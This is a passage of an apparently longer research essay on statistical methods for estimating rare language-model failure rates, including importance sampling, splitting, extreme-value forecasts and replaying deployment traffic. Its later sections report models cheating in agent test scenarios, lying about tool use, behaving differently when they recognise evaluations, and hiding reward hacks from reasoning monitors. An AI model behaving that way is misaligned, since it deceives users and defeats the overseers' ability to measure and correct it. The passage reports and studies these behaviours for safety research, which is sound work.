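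The evidence for the method's accuracy extends only to failure rates of about 1 in 10,000, and the method is most useful below that. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per prompt. A prompt with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of showing no failures in such a sample, and the comparison left out prompts that showed none. The remaining prompts at this rate would have an average reference value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so even a perfect estimator would seem to underestimate their failure rates.

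Below that level, there were no directly observed failure rates to compare the estimates with. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low with plain sampling would take about 600 billion answers without a failure. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate was zero for the same request but 14% for a rewording with practically the same meaning. Unless the zero is due to rounding, it means only that the altered model's sampled answers contained no failures.

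The estimates are still good at picking out dangerous wordings. On 100 of the requests, the evaluators took 100 plain samples from Llama-3.1-8B for each wording. The original wordings produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the rewordings with the highest estimates did so for 61%.

### Failures the sampler never reaches

Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt in two ways. It complies bluntly once in a million answers, and it complies by writing a short story once in 10,000. The altered model complies bluntly half the time but writes the story only once in a billion answers.

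Nearly every run of 1,000 samples from the altered model contains about 500 blunt failures and no stories. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 3% of that value, but the true rate is about 10⁻⁴.

The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. One run in a million contains a story, whose weight is 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁹ = 100,000, and the estimated probability from that run is 100. Averaged over all possible runs, this supplies the missing 10⁻⁴. Nobody repeats an evaluation a million times, so in practice the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred and looks precise. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem because it is calculated only from the failures that turned up.

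This example also shows that a nonzero-probability theorem contributes little to measurement. If both models end in a softmax and the evaluator samples without truncation, every finite text is possible under both, so the support condition holds and the estimator is unbiased. The condition also held in the example, but accuracy depends on how large P/Q can get, and knowing that Q is above zero doesn't limit that ratio.

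One safeguard is to blend the original model's probability for each token into the altered model's. This guarantees the support condition, but it limits the weight only loosely for long answers. With an even blend, the limit for a 200-token answer is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

A theorem that gives a numerical floor for the failure rate could be more useful, because it can reveal a bad estimate as well as a faulty test. If the floor for a model at its KL-penalised optimum is 5 × 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² means that the sampler missed most of the failures or that the model is not at that optimum.

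Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They tested another way of altering the model, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. The tests covered more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, and they had established each event's probability independently. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

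With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so about 19 in 20 estimates were within a factor of 16 of the truth. Yang and colleagues report this percentile instead of a mean squared error because the mean is dominated by a few enormous errors, which a finite number of repetitions may miss. These results are much better evidence than a comparison with 10,000 plain samples. However, they come from older or smaller models, and a program can detect a token without error but can misjudge harm.

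*Iterative Unalignment* argues that safe deployment depends on how often failures happen. It cites theoretical work only as a reason to expect small nonzero failure rates.

Researchers can also search the space of answers without altering the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and repeatedly edits a completion, accepting or rejecting each edit by a rule that favours unusual completions. When Yang and colleagues tried this on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, the search never reached one. They suspect that small edits rarely lead from ordinary text to an isolated failure.

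### Learning which prompts fail

When the prompts are random, an evaluator can change their distribution and leave the model alone. Kim and colleagues did this with mathematical word problems in which the names and numbers are slots to fill. Each template had about 100,000 variants, and the aim was to estimate the share that the model gets wrong. They used the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw prompts uniformly, run the model and note the failures.
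2. For each slot, shift probability towards the values that appear in the failures, weighting each failure to correct for the distribution it came from.
3. Repeat this ten times, drawing from the latest distribution.
4. Mix in some of the original uniform distribution, draw the final sample and reweight it.

The estimator is the same as before, with prompts in place of answers:

p̂ = (1/M) · Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

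Here f is 1 if the model fails on the prompt and 0 otherwise, P is the uniform distribution and Q is the learned one. If a tenth of Q comes from P, no weight can exceed 10. Mixing whole prompts gives a far better limit on the weights than mixing token by token, but it doesn't find failures by itself. Failures that the learned distribution misses are sampled only as often as they would be in a plain test a tenth of the size.

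This method assumes that failures cluster, as they do in model B. In the most favourable case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, it matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs. About 81% of the failures there involved a single value, 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Most gains were much smaller. With a tenth of the prompts drawn from the uniform distribution and the largest number of votes for each model, the median reduction in runs over 17 model-template combinations was about 4.6-fold. The method produced no gain for Gemini on a template where it failed on 2.6% of the variants.

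The results can be useful even when the gains are modest. On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three models would score above 99.9% on an ordinary test.

Kim and colleagues had the model answer each problem several times, took a majority vote, and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors that recur, which makes failures more concentrated. With 4 votes instead of 16, the gain falls from 156-fold to 1.06-fold. But most users get a single answer, so the measured rates can greatly understate how often they see failures. If a model gets a problem wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote among 16 answers fails at most about 6 times in 100,000.

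The method also learns only from failures already sampled, so a round without failures leaves the distribution unchanged. Even with 100,000 prompts in each of ten rounds, the largest setting Kim and colleagues used, a model with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ would produce no failures 90% of the time. They left out combinations with too few failures to support an estimate. The method therefore sharpens the estimate for failures common enough to find by ordinary sampling, but it would miss a second cluster that never turned up during learning.

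Real harmful requests don't follow a template with slots for names and fractions, so researchers would have to find a way to describe them in which the failures cluster.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

An event with a probability of one in 10,000 is hard to observe, but it may be the end of a series of steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Splitting methods estimate the steps separately and multiply:

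P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level)

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to random prompts. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies. RareTrap generates 200 random numbers and converts them into a prompt of about 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a separate, often much smaller language model. One failure the paper studies is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of computation.

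For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RareTrap began with 1,000 random prompts. The tenth with the longest replies all drew at least 878 tokens. RareTrap kept these 100 prompts and made small random changes to the numbers behind them, accepting a change only if the reply still passed 878 tokens. In the resulting group of 1,000, the top tenth passed 1,719 tokens, and in the next group 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is

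0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴

This took at most 3,700 runs. The same number of plain samples would contain 1.2 such replies on average, and would contain none 29% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 runs. In nearly all of its replies that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text.

These are rates over a strange distribution of prompts. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, so the estimate partly reflects the filter's behavior. Changing the model that supplies the vocabulary can also change the estimate. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated rate of overlong replies was 54.5% with one vocabulary and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as prevalence in deployment. They found that their estimates agreed well with plain sampling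 in four configurations, but they do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. They also note that ties, such as several replies of the same length, can bias the estimate at each step.

Splitting needs a score that rises on the way to failure. Length is ideal, because a reply has to pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Harmfulness may be a much worse score, because if refusals look alike however close the model came to complying, the algorithm has no good way to choose which prompts to keep. The initial sample can also miss the prompts that cause failures. A class of prompts that makes up one in 100,000 of the distribution is missing from the first 1,000 prompts 99% of the time, and small changes to those prompts will lead to it only if the prompts around it also score well.

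*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and splits the answer instead. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, dividing each group's total weight equally among the answers now in it.

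Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001. Of these, 990 have begun with a refusal and 10 with compliance. After rebalancing, there are 500 of each. The compliant group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each compliant answer has a weight of 0.00002. If five compliant answers end as failures and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary samples would contain at least one failure only about 10% of the time.

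This procedure is unbiased however the answers are grouped. Let a group have total weight W, and let the program fill its n places by drawing from the current members, choosing a member of weight w with probability w/W each time. Each copy gets a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of that member's copies is then

n · (w/W) · (W/n) = w

which is what it had before. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average. The noise is lowest when the answers in a group have similar chances of ending in failure, and Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to judge this. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks, with both small and larger models.

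Every token comes from the original model, so the support condition isn't an issue. The samples also remain usable if a developer later changes the definition of failure, whereas an altered model tuned to the old definition might almost never produce the failures that the new definition adds.

But a weighted ensemble can only copy unfinished answers it has already generated. If the dangerous opening occurs once in a million answers, a run with 1,000 unfinished answers includes it about 0.1% of the time. The other 99.9% of runs miss that failure mode, so the unbiased average again depends on runs that nobody is likely to see.

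Parulekar and Liu try to avoid this by splitting in the space of the model's internal activations, where the program can move in small steps without having to find a real prompt. Their method returned fewer estimates of zero than the searches over prompts. However, it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations that real prompts produce, so errors in the fit cause errors in the estimate. They traced some severe underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the distribution's tails.

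### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from prompts that have not produced a failure yet. They measure the elicitation probability of each of m test prompts and forecast the highest one among a much larger number n. First they convert each probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, with location μ and spread s. The chance that a score exceeds a high value ψ is then

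S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/s)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/s)

because 1 − e^(−u) is about u when u is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/s

One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n. Solving for that score gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper has log n − b here, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) The forecast fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to the larger n, and converts the result back into a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

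Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log pₙ by the same factor. Suppose the line gives 10⁻⁹ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
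| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |

A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing here.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Among forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude.

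The Gumbel forecast erred more often on the safer side, by overestimating risk. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, it was too low about 24% of the time. Jones and colleagues regard this tendency to overestimate as a bias to correct, since an unbiased method would be too low half the time. The bias does fairly little harm under scores that penalise underestimates more heavily.

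Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead counted keywords in 100 or 500 sampled answers per prompt, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the probabilities in that test were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type partly by comparing a search through more prompts with training a model for longer, where the logarithm of the loss falls predictably. The Gumbel assumption also implies that pₙ approaches 1 as n grows, so a large enough set of prompts must contain one that almost always causes a failure. Their data can't confirm this implication, which agrees with the theorem of Wolf and colleagues about mixtures. But a model that recovers from 99% of its bad sentences may never have an elicitation probability above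 1%, in which case the forecast would eventually be too high.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* avoids choosing a type of distribution. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with elicitation probabilities of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, this method predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. However, it can't extrapolate beyond the highest value in the test. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) = 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero for any n.

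The Gumbel forecast does extrapolate beyond the test sample, but only from the tail seen in the test prompts. If model B's dangerous class makes up a millionth of the prompts, a test of 1,000 misses it 99.9% of the time, and nothing in the test data would then make the fitted line bend upwards where the class begins. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion daily queries extends the line by six orders of magnitude, and some users are looking for the prompts that the test left out.

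## Failure rates measured on realistic use

A developer with millions of users can replay past conversations with a new model instead of inventing test prompts. Because those conversations contain requests that people make, this gives a fairly direct estimate of how often the model will fail in use. The measured rate still depends on the model, the distribution of prompts and the judge.

### Replaying real conversations

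In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. Language models graded each of the unreleased model's replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories cover unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine include inventing a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that fall into it. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on the model's real conversations and compared the two rates.

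The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence, because the researchers froze them before anyone on the team inspected the production data. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, but improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and registered a revised set on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

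The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API or coding tool, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because GPT-5.4's measured rates range from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that ranks common failures above rare ones will correlate well with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's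 rates.

Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is a harder test. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where its prompts produced no failures from any model and therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

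The main preregistered hypothesis found no support. It held that the GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The forecasts scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the statistical test gave p = 0.66. Four categories, with rates per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the results were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
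|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was almost exactly right about a threefold rise in lying about tools. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. At a billion replies a day, that would mean 352,000 cases a day rather than the predicted 17,000.

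To find the cause, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and prompts then matched production, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. This was the main source of most of the largest errors, including this one. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

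Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a coding agent may depend on files and network services that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

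The results also depend on which conversations are used. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during that time. Outside auditors can't see private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Using those prompts raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

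### Failures too rare for the sample

The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on their list. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none.

The threshold depends on two assumptions: that the audit catches every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that at most ten such behaviours exist. To keep the total chance of a miss at 5%, each behaviour may have at most a 0.5% chance of turning up fewer than ten times. That takes an expected 20 occurrences:

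20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

If the audit recognised every occurrence, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004%. The less secure assumption is that ten occurrences are always enough for the audit to recognise a behaviour. The evidence for this is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before its release. A behaviour just below the threshold would still occur almost 29,000 times a day in a billion daily replies.

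The researchers say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears is about 10%, and auditors would then have to recognise it from a single example. The researchers suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as the rare-event estimators do. This wouldn't help with failures that depend on a new capability if the old conversations never use it.

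### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they look like real ones. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It gave the same label to 5.1% of replayed conversations and to between 98.9% and 100% of those in each of six groups of traditional evaluations.

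Suppose a model fails at rate a when it treats a conversation as real and at rate b when it treats it as a test. If it treats a share w of conversations as tests, the measured rate is

(1 − w) · a + w · b

Suppose a model fails in one in 1,000 conversations when it thinks they are real, and in one in 100,000 when it thinks they are tests. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it fails in 0.095% of real use. In a test that it always recognises, it fails in 0.001% of conversations, which is 95 times too low. Running more trials only makes the estimate of that lower rate more precise. The rule of three has the same limitation, because a recognised test with no failures doesn't limit how often the model might fail when it thinks a conversation is real. It only gives an upper bound on the failure rate when the model thinks it is being tested.

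This is close to a worst case. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while working. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 1.2% of tests for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) and 26.8% of tests for scheming. More than half of the scheming samples came from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. Eight of the other fourteen scheming tests had no such mentions.

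Recognising an evaluation can also raise the measured failure rate, because a model that takes a scenario for a puzzle might use a shortcut it would avoid in someone's actual work. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that this model recognises evaluations much more often, and finds mixed evidence on how much this affects its results.

The simulated conversations had fewer mentions of testing than the real ones (0.007% against 0.018%). A reply in the forum discussion of the paper attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, which make models suspicious even in real use. The researchers say unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulation in which every tool works may underestimate failure rates.

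### What the judge counts

Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose 5 answers in 100,000 are failures, and the judge catches 90% of them (s = 0.9) but also flags one acceptable answer in 10,000 (f = 0.0001). It will flag about 14.5 answers per 100,000, of which about 10 are false alarms. When failures are rare, even a very small f can therefore distort the measured failure rate more than a mediocre s does.

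Comparing a forecast with production data doesn't expose this error if the same graders produced both numbers. Adding ten false alarms per 100,000 to both rates would make them agree better. OpenAI's results are therefore evidence that the simulation resembles production, but the graders' accuracy needs separate evidence. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports, and they acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

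Government evaluators describe their results with similar care. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating. It calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. They are lower bounds only if false alarms are also few, and the institute revised the monitor several times to reduce them. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every successful case of cheating it reported. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the software missed, so NIST presents its figures as what its current tool detected.

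*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching cheating on programming problems: extra tests hidden from the model, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. Measured against human review, the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder, and they may make up much of what remains after training removes the obvious failures.

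Some failures are visible only in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI counts a reply as a fabricated fact if it presents as true something the model's reasoning indicates is false. If the model stopped writing down its doubts, the measured rate would fall to zero even though users would still get the same false statements.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case from Google's training, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model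 carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. A monitor that counts only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a 10% drop, from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. In the formula, p rose and s fell from 89% to 64%.

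### Cheating in test scenarios

The highest failure rates that evaluators currently report for leading models are for cheating by agents. The safety startup Gray Swan has published rates for 25 scenarios in which an agent could score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

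These rates are per opportunity, so they don't show how often models cheat across all tasks. If one task in a hundred offers a similar opportunity, a rate of 0.8% means 8 cases per 100,000 tasks, and a rate of 62.8% means 628. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expects agents to meet such opportunities many times a day and recommends aiming for a rate "very close to 0%".

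Measured failure rates vary with the test scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. The ranking of models may also depend on the test. OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's test, but on CheatBench Muse Spark 1.3 came second, after Opus, with a rate of 39%, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least that often.

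Risk can rise even if the failure rate stays constant. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Measured rates and theoretical floors

None of these rates looks like the residual failure rate that the theorems describe. GPT-5.4's rate for extremist content, for example, is 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Suppose the reference model produced such content 1% of the time and the KL penalty had a strength of 0.1. Under the odds bound, a floor as high as the measured rate would require a reward gap of only about 0.54, meaning raters preferred the acceptable answer just 63% of the time. Raters presumably object to extremist propaganda more consistently than that. With a gap of 1, the floor would be a hundred times lower than the measured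 rate. OpenAI doesn't publish the real values, and the comparison would change if the failures came from prompts on which the reference model hardly ever gave an acceptable answer.

The changes in the rates from model to model are also evidence against a floor. The rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 38.0 for GPT-5.1, then fell to about 18 for the next model in the study and rose to about 39 for GPT-5.4. Traffic changed over the same months, but GPT-5's rate was less than a third of GPT-5.4's, so GPT-5.4's rate is unlikely to be the lowest that OpenAI's methods can reach.

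Cheating has a different origin. NIST traces reward hacking to training tasks that give high rewards to unintended solutions, and Gray Swan says that models often learn it in training. The reweighting formula then raises the probability of the failure instead of lowering it, as in the toy model with a mistaken judge. If cheating had always scored lower than honest work, a fully trained model would cheat less than its reference model did. A rate of 62.8% is therefore more likely to result from faulty rewards or unfinished training than from probability that training could not remove. Because all the models have a softmax, it also cannot explain a nearly eightyfold difference between them.

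The theorems might matter for failures far rarer than these, but current measurements on real traffic can't detect them. For a failure that starts at 1%, the floor at D/λ = 10 is about 60 times lower than the threshold of OpenAI's audit. An audit with the same rules would need more than 40 million conversations to detect a new behaviour at that rate, and about a trillion at D/λ = 20.

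## Arguments for and against measuring residual risk

Detecting the rarest failures could require auditing a trillion conversations, so a developer may reasonably doubt whether residual risk is worth measuring. One argument for measuring it is that the theorems make it necessary. Three arguments against are that measurement is pointless because some prompt will always bring out the failure, because nobody can verify safety, or because no probability of a catastrophe is acceptable. All four arguments depend on a premise that no theorem proves.

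### Failures are inevitable, so developers must measure them

1. Preference training leaves the probability of failure above zero.
2. With enough use, anything that has a probability above zero will happen.
3. Failures will therefore happen after release.
4. Developers can decide what to do about them only if they know how often they happen.
5. So developers have to measure the failure rate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes a similar argument, that at billions of queries a day even rare unsafe behaviour will inevitably occur. It gives the example of a million daily queries, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Dutt and colleagues likewise argue that harmful outputs remain possible, and then measure how many get past a filter. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also starts from small failure rates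 and repeated use, but concludes that developers can't consider alignment solved just because individual failures have become rare.

The claim that a nonzero failure probability will lead to a failure with "enough use" is false at any realistic scale, because the probability can be too small for a failure ever to occur. The example in *Estimating Tail Risks* avoids this problem by assuming a failure rate of at least one in a million, which is not derived from any theorem.

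The failures observed in repeated sampling and in OpenAI's real traffic make a nonzero failure probability plausible. These observations, together with the number of queries, are enough to justify counting failures, and the case for doing so would be just as strong if every proof contained a mistake.

Measurement is useful because the failure rate is uncertain, and a theorem that gave the exact rate would make it unnecessary. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in a million answers. Three million trials without a failure would lower the probability that the model is faulty from 50% to about 5%. At a billion queries a day, a faulty model would fail a thousand times daily, so the test is worth running even without a proof that perfection is impossible.

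The failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm failures cause. Großmann points out that a single failure can spread, for instance if an AI system copies itself without permission. If one failure in a thousand causes 10,000 more, a thousand initial failures a day lead to a total of 11,000, and a test that scores single replies misses most of them.

### Some prompt always works, so averages are worthless

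1. For any failure with a probability above zero, some prompt makes it likely.
2. Anyone who wants the failure can find that prompt.
3. An average over ordinary prompts hardly includes such prompts.
4. The average failure rate is therefore worthless as a guide to safety.

The opening claim states Wolf and colleagues' theorem without its conditions. Großmann cites the theorem but notes that it holds within their framework. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) objects to averages without using the theorem. It argues that mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance, whereas alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes, including those that adversarial users cause. A score of 99.9% on a benchmark is therefore less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

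The claim about prompts is false without the conditions, because no prompt changes model A's failure probability. When the conditions hold, the guaranteed prompt still gets longer as the bad component gets rarer. Going from one in a million to one in a trillion adds 2.8 sentences at β = 5. That extra length is a small obstacle for a patient attacker, but finding the right wording may take time and skill, because the proof shows only that the prompt exists.

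The average also limits how common dangerous prompts can be. If the average failure probability is p̄, the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or more can't exceed p̄/τ, because a larger share would push the average above p̄. With p̄ = 10⁻⁶, at most one prompt in 500,000 can fail half the time or more. This holds for every model and requires no assumption about mixtures. For accidental failures, the average over ordinary prompts is the right number, because somebody who asks about the dose of a medicine isn't searching for the wording that produces a wrong answer.

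For deliberate misuse it isn't. If attackers succeed on a share s of their attempts, then

failures = ordinary queries · p̄ + attack queries · s

Suppose a model receives a billion ordinary queries a day, with an average failure probability p̄ of 10⁻⁶, and 100 attack queries that succeed half the time. It would produce about 1,000 accidental failures and 50 deliberate ones. If the developer then cuts p̄ a hundredfold without hindering the attacks, 10 accidental failures and 50 deliberate ones remain. The accidental failures, which p̄ measures, fall from 95% of the total to 17%, so p̄ becomes a worse summary of the risk as ordinary use gets safer. The 50 deliberate failures may also do more harm than the original 1,000 accidental ones, because attackers choose what they ask for. Evaluators who care about misuse therefore also need to measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs to get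 a harmful answer.

A model can be misused without any single answer counting as a failure. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers facing unfamiliar software. A model explains its architecture, interprets logs and adapts existing code, and each answer is acceptable by itself. Measuring failure on the average or worst prompt would miss this danger, because the test B returns 0 for every answer. The developer would have to define failure over a series of requests.

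The failed 0.1% of cases are worth reading closely because they show what goes wrong and whether the failures cluster. They don't show how often users will encounter such failures, which the other number is meant to measure. *Epistemic Norms* follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests, and the rule of three gives one measure of severity. A million answers without a failure are a severe test of the claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 answers, because a model that failed more often would almost never produce that result. The same result is a weak test of the claim that the model fails less than once in a billion answers, because a model with ten times that rate would still pass 99% of the time.

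### Nobody can verify safety, so no measurement counts

1. No algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it is safe.
2. Nobody can therefore establish that a particular model is safe.
3. A test covers only a finite number of cases.
4. A clean test is therefore no evidence of safety.

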